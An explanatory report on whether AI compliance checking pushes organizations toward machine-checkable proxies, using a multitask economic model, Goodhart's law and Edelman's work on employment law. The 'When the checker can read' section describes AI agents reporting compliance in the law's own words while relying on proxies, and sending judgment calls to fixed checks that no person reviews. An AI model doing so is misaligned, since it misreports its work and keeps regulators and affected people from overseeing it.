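# When AI systems enforce rules, does compliance drift toward what machines can check?

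## What it would mean for compliance to drift

Compliance is the work an organization does to follow the laws that apply to it and to show that it does. Banks screen customers for money laundering, employers record the hours their staff work, and companies that hold personal data protect it from theft. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* (O'Keefe and Frazier, 2026) cites an estimate that financial-crime compliance costs $61 billion in the United States and Canada. Companies have long used software for parts of compliance. Some now use AI systems that read a rule and judge whether the company obeys it, and regulators have started to build such systems too.

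A machine can test some parts of a rule more easily than others, and the worry is that people will come to treat those parts as the whole rule. Compliance drift is a shift over time in what people do or accept as following a rule, away from the rule's aim and toward what the checks cover. To show that automated checking causes this shift, one must compare a company with its own past or with similar companies that lack the software, rather than with perfect compliance, which human inspectors with paper checklists never achieved either. A company that did poor work before it bought the software and does the same poor work afterwards has not drifted.

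The trade press also uses "compliance drift" for something that AI agents detect inside a bank, as in PYMNTS's *Banks Use AI Agents to Catch Compliance Drift Earlier* (2026). This report uses it for drift that the agents themselves might cause. An agent that measures a bank only against the agent's own checks could not detect that kind of drift.

### Rules, standards and proxies

Legal scholars distinguish rules, whose content is fixed in advance ("55 mph"), from standards, whose content is left to later judgment ("a reasonable speed"). Kaplow's *Rules Versus Standards* (1992) defines the difference by whether the law gets its content before or after people act, and treats how detailed the law is as a separate matter. A tax code can run to thousands of pages and still consist mostly of rules. Rules can also forbid safe conduct and permit dangerous conduct. A 55 mph limit forbids driving faster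 on an empty road where it would be safe, and permits driving at 55 in fog, where it would be reckless.

Tax software is the clearest success of automated compliance so far. *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) attributes this to inputs that are mostly numbers, reasoning that is mostly arithmetic, and evidence that always links back to a document. Few duties are like this, and many combine something a program can check with something that takes judgment. Rhodes (2026), in *Not Self-Decidable*, gives the example of a firm that must disclose material conflicts of interest within three business days. A program can check the deadline by comparing two dates, but deciding whether a conflict was "material" takes judgment. If the program only looks for a disclosure that mentions a conflict, it will pass firms whose compliance nobody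 has assessed.

Such a program relies on a machine-checkable proxy, which is a computer test that stands in for a legal duty. For example, *Article 32 Security of processing*, part of the UK's General Data Protection Regulation, sets a standard by requiring a company that holds personal data to ensure "a level of security appropriate to the risk". The company must weigh the state of the art, the cost, the nature and purposes of what it does with the data, and the likelihood and severity of harm to people. Suppose the company buys software that checks every night whether multi-factor login is on and returns yes or no. Multi-factor login requires a second proof of identity besides a password. The test is sensible because a company without multi-factor login will often fall short of the duty, but a company with it may fall short as well.

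In 2025 the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, fined Advanced Computer Software Group, a supplier to the National Health Service, £3.07 million. According to the ICO's *Software provider fined £3m following 2022 ransomware attack* (2025), hackers got in through a customer account that lacked multi-factor login and took the personal information of 79,404 people, including details of how to enter the homes of 890 people receiving care. Advanced had installed multi-factor login on many of its systems, but the ICO found its security inadequate because of gaps in that coverage, a lack of comprehensive vulnerability scanning, and poor patching (the installation of security fixes).

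Software can test for all three failings, and a check of every external account would have found the open one. The company might well have passed a check of its main systems alone. Even the fuller set of tests would not show whether directions for entering a patient's home deserved stronger protection than an ordinary address. The ICO does not blame a compliance tool for what went wrong at Advanced, so the case illustrates the gap between proxy and duty but does not show drift.

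Regtech is technology that firms use to comply with regulation, and suptech is technology that regulators use to supervise firms. Both grew after the 2008 financial crisis, when new requirements gave both firms and regulators more work. The Financial Stability Board (FSB) advises the G20 governments. In a survey for its report *The use of supervisory and regulatory technology by authorities and regulated institutions* (2020), most of the authorities that responded already had a strategy for suptech, innovation or data. The report also warns against relying too much on methods that learn from historical data, and against tools whose workings are hard to see.

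The newest tools are compliance agents, AI systems that interpret rules, gather evidence, and judge or carry out compliance with little human direction. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) reports that the company Norm Ai sells agents that supervise other AI systems in regulated businesses, and that an affiliated law firm uses Norm Ai's agents to act as outside counsel. PYMNTS's *Watchdogs Build Their Own Agents to Keep Up* (2026) lists the UK's Financial Conduct Authority among the regulators developing their own agents.

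### Three kinds of drift

Effort drift is probably the easiest to measure. It occurs when an organization moves work from the unchecked parts of a duty to the checked parts. In the security example, staff who used to review which employees can open which records now spend their week getting every account to show multi-factor login as on. Economists have a formal account of why this should happen, but finding out whether it does requires evidence from time sheets, budgets and inspections. That evidence would have to show that the unchecked work shrank, in hours or in quality. If a company spends more on login and the same as before on everything else, that is not effort drift. Unchecked work could also grow, since software that takes over a dull check frees the people who used to do it by hand. Such growth would be evidence against effort drift.

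Meaning drift is a change of belief in which people inside an organization come to think that passing the check is what the rule requires. To detect it, a researcher has to ask them. The researcher could describe a company whose accounts all have multi-factor login but whose servers have gone a year without a security fix, and ask security staff whether it meets its legal duty. If staff say yes more often after their employer adopts the software, and staff elsewhere do not, that is evidence of meaning drift. If they say no but neglect their own servers anyway because nobody looks, their effort has drifted but not their beliefs. Staff who know what they are leaving undone might respond to a surprise inspection, while those who think passing the check is enough would be puzzled by one.

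Official drift occurs when regulators, courts or legislators accept the check as compliance. Lauren Edelman's theory of legal endogeneity describes a form of this much older than AI, in which the organizations a law regulates shape what courts take the law to require. Acceptance comes in degrees. *Article 32 Security of processing* already allows a company to offer an approved certification as one "element" in demonstrating compliance, so the certificate is only evidence. A safe harbor goes further by protecting a firm from liability, or presuming it compliant, if the firm does a specified thing. Evidence of official drift would include investigations that a regulator closed because a check was passed, or judgments that treated a pass as sufficient, where the same body used to ask about the actual risk.

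The Advanced fine is a small piece of evidence against official drift, because the ICO penalized the company even though it had some multi-factor login. When announcing the fine, the Information Commissioner urged every organization to put multi-factor login on all its external connections. That comes close to treating the proxy as necessary, but official drift would require the regulator to treat it as sufficient.

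The three can occur separately and in any order. A regulator could endorse a check that companies privately consider a formality, and a company could forget the duty while its regulator still enforces it in full.

### Fraud, shortcuts and deliberate choices

Several other things resemble drift but call for different responses. The most obvious is fraud. *Government-to-Robot Enforcement* (Morse, 2019) gives the example of Volkswagen, which altered the emission measurement systems in its vehicles to evade environmental regulations. In the security example, a company would commit fraud if it rigged the software to report multi-factor login where there is none. Drift can happen without any lie, because every reading can be true while the duty is still unmet. Symbolic compliance overlaps more with drift. It consists of policies and procedures that signal obedience to a law whether or not they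 achieve its aim. But a company may have complied this way from its first day, in which case its compliance has not drifted.

Honest simplification is harder to tell apart from drift. US wage regulations, which date from the days of paper records, let employers round starting and stopping times to the nearest quarter hour, provided employees are still paid properly for the time they actually work. Software can apply the rounding in one line of code, but the proviso is harder to code. If staff are sometimes early and sometimes late, the errors roughly cancel and the shortcut is fair. Morse describes an employer whose policies effectively prevent lateness, so staff are sometimes early but never late, and every error favors the employer. Assuming 40 million workers each lose six minutes a day at $10 an hour, the loss would be about $8 billion a year. A shortcut like this becomes drift when its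 errors run in one direction and people stop asking whether the proviso holds.

A legislature may also replace a standard with a clear rule on purpose. It could repeal "appropriate security" and require multi-factor login on every external account, accepting that the rule will miss some dangers in exchange for certainty. In Lawfare's *AI Will Automate Compliance. How Can AI Policy Capitalize?*, O'Keefe and Frazier suggest a milder change, in which regulators might treat a firm's proper use of compliance AI as evidence, open to rebuttal, that the firm complies. Adopting that idea after open debate would be a choice, good or bad, rather than drift. The distinction is less clear if lawmakers merely write down what the industry's tools already test. It then depends on whether anyone considered what the tests leave out.

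Principles often become rules without any debate. In *Technologies of Compliance* (2010), the law professor Kenneth Bamberger argued that the programmers who build compliance systems are in effect interpreting the law. Caroline Bradley, reviewing the paper for Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, wrote that the software turns principles into rules even when regulators may have chosen principles on purpose. This happens in private, and the managers who rely on the software may not fully understand the change.

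### When the checker can read

Bamberger was writing about software that applies fixed rules. A person decides beforehand what to test, and the program tests it the same way every time. Vague words are a serious obstacle to this. *Responsible automatically processable regulation* (Guitton, Mayer and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a traffic rule that a driver may overtake only if there is "a suitable gap" ahead. To automate the rule fully, someone has to define the gap, allowing for speed, acceleration and weather, and in doing so settles a question that the law left open.

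Language models do not need the definition in advance. They can interpret a requirement, read a company's own documents and reason over both. *CTRAG* (2026) presents this as their advantage over rule-based checkers, but lists invented facts, poor attribution of evidence and weak explanations as remaining barriers. O'Keefe and Frazier expect future agents to track changes in the law, turn them into internal procedures, file reports and correspond with regulators. Automation would help less with physical security, work that by law or by nature needs a human, and waiting periods.

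An agent could make the check match the security duty much more closely. It could read the list of customer accounts, the patching records and the company's risk assessment, and find that one customer logs in by a route the nightly test never covers.

An AI agent could also hide the gap between what it checked and what the law requires. When the older tool reports "multi-factor login: on", anyone can see what that omits. An agent reports that security is appropriate to the risk, in the law's own words, but it may have relied on a well-written policy document that nobody follows. In that case the agent has still used a proxy, but readers can't see this from its verdict.

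Early tests suggest this is a real possibility. In *ReguSim* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), language models monitored simulated markets for manipulation. When the researchers removed actor names that gave away each trader's role, the models' detection scores fell by 8 to 18 percentage points, so part of their apparent skill had come from those names rather than from the traders' conduct. Rhodes asked four models which conditions in a set of rules a fixed check could settle. The models agreed almost perfectly on clear cases but far less on regulatory text, and on rules written for a working AI agent, all four tended to call matters of judgment checkable. These were older models, and a language model supplied the reference answers for the real rules, so the exact error rates may be unreliable. A newer reasoning model that Rhodes added later showed the same tendency more strongly. This tendency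 is troubling because a matter of judgment that an agent sends to a fixed check never reaches a person.

Agents can write the fixed checks too. *Code-as-Auditor* (Kim, 2026) describes a system that translates regulations into checklists and executable decision trees. In tests on privacy scenarios, its assessments were more accurate and better supported by evidence, which favors automation. But when an agent writes the checks, it can introduce a proxy that no person chose. One piece of software may also serve thousands of companies. Morse sees an advantage in this, because when the US government finds an error in the tax program TurboTax, it reportedly works with the maker to correct it for every user at once. An error that nobody recognizes would spread just as widely.

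The evidence on drift is uneven. Theory explains why drift should occur but doesn't measure how much there is. Sociolegal research follows courts and workplaces over decades, though the checks it studies are human procedures. Natural experiments with automatic monitoring come closest to showing cause and effect, but most involve simple machines and narrow duties. Experiments on AI models don't test the organizations that use them. Audits of compliance tools show what the tools check but not how companies respond. Case reports are detailed but lack a comparison group. The conduct of regulators is the most direct evidence of official drift, but few regulators have yet had to rule on an AI agent's verdict.

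## Theories of why checked duties crowd out unchecked ones

Economists explain effort drift with a model of someone who has several tasks, only some of which an employer can measure. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, built the standard version to explain why many employers pay a fixed wage even where good measures of output exist, when existing theory implied that they should tie wages to results. One of their examples is the dispute over paying teachers by their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing in favor of the basic skills on the test. Both sides could be right, since a teacher can work harder overall and still teach less of what the test leaves out.

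### The multitask model

The model has an agent who does the work and a principal who benefits from it, such as an employee and an employer or a company and its regulator. The agent decides how much effort to put into each task, at a cost that depends on all the efforts together. The principal can't observe effort directly and sees only a signal of it for each task. Each signal contains random error, which for some tasks is so large that the signal is useless. The principal offers a fixed payment plus a set rate per unit of each signal. The agent then works on each task up to the point where one more unit of effort costs as much as it earns. Knowing this, the principal picks the rates that maximize the total benefit after subtracting the agent's costs and the burden of an income that depends partly on luck.

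A two-task version for data security shows how this works. Let *a* be the amount of checked work a company does, such as getting every account to show multi-factor login as on. Let *b* be the amount of unchecked work, such as finding out which records would do most harm if stolen and protecting them better. Suppose the two together cost the company

(*a*² + *b*²)/2 + *gab*

Because of the squares, each extra unit of work is harder than the one before. The number *g* measures how much doing one kind of work makes the other harder. If the same three engineers do both, *g* is positive, because an engineer who is busy with logins has less time for anything else. It is zero if separate teams do the two kinds of work and don't interfere with each other.

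The company also gains 1 from each unit of either kind of work, whether or not anyone checks it. This intrinsic reward might be a lower chance of a breach, or the pride staff take in doing the job properly. Holmstrom and Milgrom likewise assume that people will do some work without incentive pay, and their results depend on it. Without that assumption, nobody would do any unchecked work, so a check could not displace it.

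Now add a reward *r* for each unit of checked work, such as a contract from a customer who wants to see the login report. The company does best where the gain from one more unit of each kind of work equals its cost:

1 + *r* = *a* + *gb*

1 = *b* + *ga*

Solving the two equations gives *a* = (1 + *r* − *g*)/(1 − *g*²) and *b* = (1 − *g*(1 + *r*))/(1 − *g*²). The table shows the results for a few values, including one case where the company also earns a reward for *b*.

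| Competition (*g*) | Reward for *a* | Reward for *b* | Checked work *a* | Unchecked work *b* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.33 | 0.33 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.50 | 1.00 |

A reward of *g* = 0.5 doubles the checked work and halves the unchecked work. The company values *b* as much as before but does less of it, because the engineers are busier and an hour for *b* is harder to spare. Total work rises from 1.33 to 1.67, so the company could truthfully report that it does more for security than before. If *g* were 1, the unchecked work would stop.

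Rewarding both kinds of work raises both to 1, which is better than no rewards, so the problem comes from checking only one part of the duty. When *g* is zero, checking *a* has no effect on *b*.

*g* can also be negative. To check logins, a company has to list all its customer accounts, and the list may help engineers find those that hold sensitive records. With *g* at −0.5, a reward of 0.5 for checked work raises unchecked work too, from 2 to 2.33. Holmstrom and Milgrom make the same point about teachers. If teaching basic skills makes it easier to teach higher-order thinking, the case for rewarding test scores gets stronger. In the model, then, whether automated checks crowd out other work depends on *g*, which could well differ between two companies that run the same software.

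### When the loss does harm

Less unchecked work is effort drift, but it leaves the public worse off only if *a* cannot substitute for *b*. If the two are interchangeable, security depends on their sum, and the reward raises it from 1.33 to 1.67 even though *b* falls. At the other extreme, if attackers always find the weakest point, security is only as good as the smaller of the two, and the same reward halves it from 0.67 to 0.33.

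An intermediate case multiplies *a* by *b*, so that each makes the other more valuable. Security is 0.44 with no reward, rises to 0.5 with a reward of 0.25, returns to 0.44 with a reward of 0.5, and falls to zero with a reward of 1. Because light checking helps here but heavy checking hurts, a regulator who saw good results from a pilot scheme could badly misjudge what happens once large contracts depend on the score.

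At *g* = 0.5, every extra unit of *a* displaces half a unit of *b*. If each unit of work has a constant value, rewarding *a* therefore does harm when a unit of *b* is worth more than twice as much as a unit of *a*. Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula for the best reward gives the same threshold. When *a* is measured exactly, the best reward in this example is the public value of a unit of *a* minus *g* times the public value of a unit of *b*, which is zero when *b* is worth exactly twice as much as *a*.

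Checked duties can crowd out unchecked ones however accurate the check is. Holmstrom and Milgrom illustrate this with a homeowner who can see whether a contractor finishes on time but can't measure courtesy, attention to detail or helpful advice. They assume the job is worthless if the contractor neglects these qualities entirely, and the contractor can divide time freely between them and speed. The best contract of the kind they study then has no bonus for finishing on time, because any bonus would draw all the contractor's effort into speed. Such bonuses are common in commercial construction. Holmstrom and Milgrom attribute this to more standardized work and to buyers who can specify and monitor its quality.

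A more accurate login check therefore does not by itself protect *b*, and it could make matters worse. Random error in a measure is a reason to attach a weaker reward to it, so a regulator or customer who forgets about *b* will see a more accurate check as a reason to attach a stronger one.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest a remedy that needs no new measurement. An employer can give the easily measured tasks to one worker, with strong incentives, and the rest to another worker on a fixed wage. A company could separate the engineers who keep the login report green from those who assess risk, which would bring *g* close to zero. But the two teams would still share a budget, and executives who see only the login report may move money to the team responsible for it.

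The evidence in the 1991 paper concerns how firms arrange pay. Electronics companies tended to employ their own sales staff where individual sales were hard to measure. Fast-food franchisees keep at least 90% of their sales, while managers of company-owned restaurants typically get no explicit incentive pay. Both patterns fit the model and suggest that employers take the problem seriously. But neither directly shows anyone neglecting an unmeasured task, and that evidence has to come from field studies of monitoring.

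### Goodhart's and Campbell's laws

People who worry about metrics usually cite Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". The name comes from a remark the economist Charles Goodhart made about monetary policy in 1975. According to *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025), Keith Hoskin later reformulated the remark and Marilyn Strathern popularized it.

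The two-task example shows how this can happen even when the software measures *a* correctly. Before anyone rewards *a*, a company that cares more about security does more of both *a* and *b*, so a regulator who measures *a* also learns about *b*. If two companies care equally about security but one has a customer who pays for good login reports, that company scores 1.33 on *a* and does 0.33 of *b*, while the other scores 0.67 on *a* and does 0.67 of *b*. A regulator who still uses *a* as a guide to *b* will wrongly conclude that the first company does more of *b*.

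Campbell's law is broader. It holds that the more a number matters to decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the activity it was meant to monitor. Campbell (1976), in *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change*, was writing about statistics that governments use to judge social programs. Holmstrom and Milgrom give an example of corrupting the number, a geography teacher in South Carolina who passed students the answers to a statewide test in 1989. Compliance drift belongs to the second kind of damage, distortion of the activity. A teacher who drops essay writing to drill for the test does this kind of damage without cheating, and no audit of the scores would catch it.

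Both laws are maxims that apply to every measure alike, so they do little to help a regulator decide which checks to keep. In the multitask model, harm occurs only when the tasks compete and *a* is a poor substitute for *b*, and it grows with the size of the reward. Under this model, a regulator could, for example, try lowering the reward, checking *b* too, or assigning the two tasks to different staff.

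El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, find a different condition by treating the gap between the measure and the goal as random. They distinguish a weak form of the law, in which pushing the measure too far is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. They prove that the form depends on how often very large gaps occur. Roughly, a company can get an outstanding score because it is outstandingly secure or because the score greatly overstates its security. If very large gaps are common enough, they account for most of the top scores, and choosing companies by score then favors those with overstated security. This matters most under heavy optimization. A modest improvement in a poor score probably reflects real work, while a near-perfect score from an AI agent that has tried thousands of ways to raise it deserves more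 suspicion.

### When people stop caring about the unchecked part

The multitask model explains effort drift but not meaning drift, because it holds the company's own concern for *b* fixed at 1. *The Question Concerning Technology in Compliance*, a law symposium essay that draws on philosophy and psychology, gives a reason to doubt that this concern stays fixed. The essay argues that compliance programs built on technology and those built on culture undermine each other, so a firm that insists on both may succeed at neither.

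If staff came to care slightly less about unchecked work, they could do much less of it. Suppose that after a year of nightly login reports, they value unchecked work at 0.8 per unit instead of 1. With *g* and the reward both at 0.5, the amount of unchecked work, *b*, falls from 0.33 to 0.07. Even with *g* at zero, where checking *a* should not affect *b*, it falls from 1 to 0.8. Separating the two teams would not prevent this loss of concern, because it does not come from competition for hours. The arithmetic shows only how much such a loss would matter; whether checks cause it is a psychological question.

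### Who decides what to check

Holmstrom and Milgrom treat the line between measurable and unmeasurable tasks as a fact about the work, but in compliance software programmers draw that line. Bamberger's argument that programmers in effect interpret the law describes how they do so. According to Bradley's review in Jotwell, different kinds of experts each build part of the system and communicate imperfectly with one another. The resulting software is meant to manage risk but becomes a source of it. In terms of the model, a programmer who leaves a duty out of a check moves it from *a*, the measured tasks, to *b*, the unmeasured ones. Managers may then not realize that the duty exists and so put no effort into it.

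Bamberger objects to leaving such choices to "private third-parties invisible to regulators". He proposes more transparency, more technical expertise among regulators, closer collaboration between regulators and firms, and a recognized role for human judgment.

In *Code-ifying the Law*, Escher, Bilik and colleagues (2024) studied how people translate law into software. They asked fifteen teams to build a tool that tells debtors how an extract from the US Bankruptcy Code applies to them. Nine teams had only computer scientists, and six paired a computer scientist with an upper-level law student. The extract covers debts from fraud, family support and student loans. Bankruptcy cancels a student loan only if repaying it would cause "undue hardship", a phrase whose meaning courts have worked out case by case.

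The law students recognized that "undue hardship" was open to interpretation, but five of the six mixed teams still made the courts' tests stricter and more definite, because they thought code needed clear categories. Many of the law students replaced a "minimal standard of living" with the federal poverty line, although courts have canceled the loans of people who were not in poverty. The sixth team's tool sent users to a lawyer. None of the computer scientists working without a lawyer saw that the phrase was ambiguous. Six of their nine tools asked users whether they faced undue hardship, two used a definition from disability law, and one left out the exception and treated every student loan as impossible to cancel.

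This supports Bamberger's claim that translation into code changes the law, and shows one way that happens even when someone with legal training is involved. It does not show that the change favors whoever commissions the software. These tools were too harsh on debtors, whereas a company that writes its own compliance check has reason to prefer a lenient one. The teams were also students on a short assignment, and a bank's compliance department would test its software more thoroughly.

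The tools did badly on the clear parts of the law too. Only two of the fifteen correctly handled a person with more than one type of debt, and having a law student on the team made little difference. Some teams thought a fraudster could escape repayment by enrolling in school. The two-task example assumes that *a* is measured correctly, which may be optimistic in practice. Most participants were still willing to put their tools on a public legal advice website, and 15 of the 19 computer scientists, but none of the law students, would have let court clerks use them to decide cases.

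A popular program spreads its makers' interpretations of the rules to its users, along with any errors. Intuit settled many debatable points of tax law when it wrote TurboTax (IEEE Technology and Society Magazine, 2022), and millions of users implicitly adopt those answers.

### Could machines check everything?

Casey and Niblett, in *The Death of Rules and Standards*, expect technology to remove the problem that Bamberger describes. Lawmakers would enact a broad goal, and machines would translate it into a simple command for every situation. A person facing a legal choice would receive only the command that applies, which they call a micro-directive. It would be as clear as a rule and as sensitive to circumstances as a standard. A care company, for example, might receive a command to protect its directions for entering patients' homes with a separate password and to let only the carers on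 duty open them.

If this worked, the machine would turn each part of the duty into a command it could check, leaving nothing in *b*. The company would then be in the third row of the table, with both kinds of work at 1. This is a serious objection to the crowding-out argument, which depends on the machine being unable to check some of the duty.

But a machine can write good commands only if lawmakers state the whole goal. If its only goal were to prevent data theft, it might order a care company to delete its patient records. Lawmakers would have to say how much weight to give patient care, cost and convenience, which a word like "appropriate" lets them avoid. Anything they omitted would become a new *b* and would be harder to notice, because a person who gets an exact command for each occasion has little reason to think about what the law is for. One advantage of Casey and Niblett's scheme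 over the software Bamberger studied is that legislators would set the goal in public, where people could object to it.

### If compliance becomes nearly free

Crowding out also depends on staff time being scarce, and Ohm (2025) argues in *Toward Compliance Zero* that AI will drive the cost of complying with regulation close to zero. Ohm considers most compliance work to be among the simpler kinds of legal work, and cites experiments in which AI tools made law students faster and improved the quality of most of their work. Ohm also reviews the European Union's AI Act, which critics have called crippling, and concludes that AI could do at least part of the work for every obligation said to be burdensome. Cheap AI consultancies would extend the savings to small firms.

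A German case suggests that courts may demand more as the technology improves. German copyright law allows people to copy online material for data mining unless the owner has objected in a "machine readable" way. Website owners often object through robots.txt, a small file that lists which automated visitors are welcome. In a suit against LAION, a nonprofit that had compiled the addresses of billions of images, copyright owners argued that a ban in a site's ordinary terms of service should count too. A trial court in Hamburg agreed, reasoning that current language models can find and understand such terms. The court did not accept a check of robots.txt as a substitute for respecting the owner's wishes once machines could read those wishes directly. This is the opposite of official drift, though it is only one trial court's ruling on one narrow point.

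Ohm is mainly interested in the politics of regulation, where cheap compliance would remove a standard objection to new rules. The argument also applies to drift, because a machine that does the checked work frees staff for the unchecked work. AI could also help with the unchecked work, which would make *b* easier and perhaps checkable.

The two-task example gives this argument only partial support. In the case with *g* and the reward for *a* at 0.5, *b* is 0.33. Suppose AI doubles the checked work that staff get done in an hour. If the reward keeps growing with the score, *b* drops to zero, because an hour of checked work now brings twice the reward and the company puts even more hours into *a*. If the check is pass or fail, and the company gains nothing from going beyond its present level of 1.33, staff reach that level in half the time and *b* doubles to 0.67, the level it had before anyone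 rewarded the check. If the checked work took no staff time at all, *b* would reach 1. If AI doubled what staff achieve per hour on both kinds of work, *b* would rise to 1.33 even if the reward kept growing with the score.

So the argument works best for pass-or-fail checks and for AI that makes the unchecked work cheaper too. Whether AI will do the latter is partly unresolved, because Ohm's definition of cost includes paperwork and work that takes interpretation and judgment, but excludes the changes in conduct that a law demands. If a city bans facial recognition, for example, the definition excludes what the police department spends on dismantling its cameras and finding other ways to investigate. In the security example, AI might make it almost free to work out that patients' addresses need better protection, but rebuilding the system that stores them could cost as much as before. Ohm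 accepts that AI will only partly automate cybersecurity.

Ohm also predicts that AI will replace compliance experts, which is in tension with the hope that it will free them for better work. If the company in the pass-or-fail case cuts the saved hours from its payroll, *b* stays at 0.33. Regulators could also use up the savings. Ohm warns that cheap compliance may tempt lawmakers to write rules too complex for people to understand. If regulators responded to the AI by doubling the level a company must reach to pass, *b* would return to 0.33.

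### Where the predictions differ

The multitask model and Ohm's argument make opposite predictions about a company that automates a check and keeps its staff. If the multitask model is right, the company should put fewer hours and less money into unchecked work, with the largest drop where the same people do both checked and unchecked work and a higher score keeps bringing more reward. If Ohm is right that easier compliance frees effort for substance, those hours should rise, most clearly where the check is pass or fail. A company that dismisses the staff is a poor test of either view, because the saved hours are no longer available for unchecked work.

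The size of the stakes should help distinguish effort drift from meaning drift. If companies neglect unchecked work because checked work pays better, the neglect should be worst where large contracts or fines depend on the check, and slight where nothing depends on it. If people neglect unchecked work because the daily report has changed their idea of the duty, the neglect could be just as bad at companies that run the software only for their own information.

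Another test would be to extend the checks to cover *b*. In the multitask model, this repairs the damage. If technology erodes the culture that makes people care, more checks could improve whatever they measure and worsen everything still unmeasured. On Casey and Niblett's account, less should go unmeasured as machines gather more data, so fewer breaches should happen at companies that passed every check. Bamberger's theory implies that companies with the same software will overlook the same things, and that a company that changes supplier will start to overlook different ones.

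Removing a check might be the most informative experiment, though companies rarely have a reason to run it. If staff have changed only their effort, *b* should return from 0.33 to 0.67 once the reward is gone. If they have also come to value unchecked work less, at 0.8 instead of 1, *b* should recover only to 0.40.

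## How courts and companies came to treat procedures as compliance

In the multitask model, a customer or regulator decides what to check and the company responds. Lauren Edelman, a sociologist and legal scholar, studied employment discrimination law, where employers largely devised the check themselves and courts later accepted it. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned American employers from discriminating by race, color, religion, sex or national origin. Employers responded with written policies, complaint procedures and special offices. Over the following decades, federal judges increasingly took these as signs that an employer had not discriminated.

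These procedures were proxies in much the same way as the login test, though no machine was involved. Anyone can confirm that a company has an antidiscrimination policy by asking for a copy. But the policy doesn't show whether a manager passed over a candidate because she was a woman, which depends on the manager's motives.

*Working Law* (Edelman, 2016) describes how this process, legal endogeneity, unfolds. A vague law leaves employers unsure what to do. Professionals tell them how much legal risk they face and how to reduce it. The procedures they recommend spread from one employer to the next, and managers reinterpret the law as a matter of ordinary good management. When employees sue, lawyers use the procedures as evidence. Eventually judges infer compliance from the procedures, which is official drift.

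### A vague law and the people who explained it

The Civil Rights Act made discrimination illegal without clearly defining it. Talking About Organizations' *Organizations and Law* (2024), a podcast episode on Edelman's work, says that employers are left to work out a law's meaning for themselves when the law is ambiguous, constrains how organizations operate, and is weakly enforced. The Act fits this description well. For example, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that handles discrimination complaints, could not sue private employers until 1972.

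Personnel managers, consultants and employment lawyers offered to explain what the law required. They had an interest in making the legal threat look serious, because that made their expertise more valuable. In *Professional Construction of Law* (1992), Edelman, Abraham and Erlanger concluded that personnel and legal journals greatly exaggerated the threat of lawsuits for wrongful dismissal. In *When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose* (2015), Krieger, Best and Edelman report that employment lawyers also assured clients that compliance procedures could protect them from liability for discrimination, and that employers' lawyers later made the same argument to judges.

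In *Legal Environments and Organizational Governance*, Edelman (1990) traced personnel practices in 52 organizations to find out how the procedures spread. She used event-history analysis, which estimates how likely an organization without a procedure is to adopt one in a given year and what raises or lowers that chance. She concluded that the civil rights laws of the 1960s had made arbitrary management look illegitimate, which led employers to give staff more formal protections, such as grievance procedures.

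In *Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures* (1992), Edelman used a national survey of 346 organizations to model when they created antidiscrimination rules and equal opportunity offices. Organizations with close ties to government tended to create them first, and others followed as the new structures became normal. Krieger and colleagues point out that no equal employment statute explicitly required any particular structure.

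These studies show when the procedures spread but not what they achieved. An employer might create a grievance procedure because its competitors have one, because it expects the procedure to reduce discrimination, or both, and researchers can't tell which from the date of adoption. Edelman used the phrase "merely symbolic" only for structures that do nothing more than signal respect for the law, and she did not mean that every symbolic structure is empty.

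The people who ran the procedures also had their own ideas about the law's purpose. Edelman, Erlanger and Lande (1993), in *Internal Dispute Resolution*, interviewed staff who handle discrimination complaints inside organizations. They tended to see civil rights law as a general standard of fairness and to recast discrimination claims as typical management problems. Someone who complained of racism might have the dispute settled without any finding about race. Krieger and colleagues describe a similar change in management writing on diversity, where the term came to cover differences in dress style as well as race.

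This is close to meaning drift, although interviews at a single time can't show that the complaint handlers used to think differently. A broad idea of fairness can also help employees, because a handler may correct bad treatment that no court would call discrimination. Dobbin and Sutton's *The Strength of a Weak State* (1998) offers better evidence of change over time. The study covered 279 organizations and found that new employment laws led them to create personnel, antidiscrimination, safety and benefits departments to manage compliance. Middle managers later stopped connecting these departments with public policy and justified them in purely economic terms, which could make the departments easier to cut when money was short. This differs from mistaking a check for the duty, because the managers no longer saw the departments as a response to a duty at all.

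### How grievance procedures became a legal defense

Edelman, Uggen and Erlanger (1999), in *The Endogeneity of Legal Regulation*, traced how internal grievance procedures moved from professional advice into court opinions. They called the grievance procedure a "rational myth", meaning that people accepted it as a sensible way to respond to the law before anyone had shown that it was. Personnel professionals promoted the procedures as protection against lawsuits, and employers adopted them partly for that reason. Courts then began to give the procedures weight, so the promised protection became real whether or not the procedures reduced discrimination. Some courts still held employers liable despite their procedures, as Talking About Organizations notes.

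In the sexual harassment case *Meritor Savings Bank v. Vinson* (1986), a bank argued that it was not liable because it had a policy against discrimination and a grievance procedure that its employee Mechelle Vinson had not used. The Supreme Court rejected the argument. The procedure apparently required Vinson to complain first to her supervisor, who was the man she accused. But the Court added that the bank would have had a substantially stronger case if its procedure had been better designed to encourage victims to come forward.

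By 1997, 95% of American companies had grievance procedures for harassment, according to Dobbin and Kalev's *Why Sexual Harassment Programs Backfire* (2020). In 1998, in *Faragher v. City of Boca Raton* and *Burlington Industries v. Ellerth*, the Supreme Court created a defense for employers whose supervisors harass staff without dismissing, demoting or similarly penalizing them. The employer has to show that it took reasonable care to prevent and correct harassment, and that the employee unreasonably failed to use the opportunities it provided to do so.

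Professionals had promised legal protection before the Supreme Court granted it, as Edelman, Uggen and Erlanger's account predicts. But that order of events doesn't prove that employers caused the Court's decision. Employers and the Court could both have been following the EEOC, which in 1980 had issued guidelines urging employers to prevent harassment, partly by telling employees how to complain.

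The 1998 decisions are also closer to a deliberate choice than to drift. The Court explained that it wanted to give employers a reason to prevent harassment, and it did not treat a written policy as enough. Boca Raton had a policy but lost because the city had never distributed it to the lifeguards and other beach staff.

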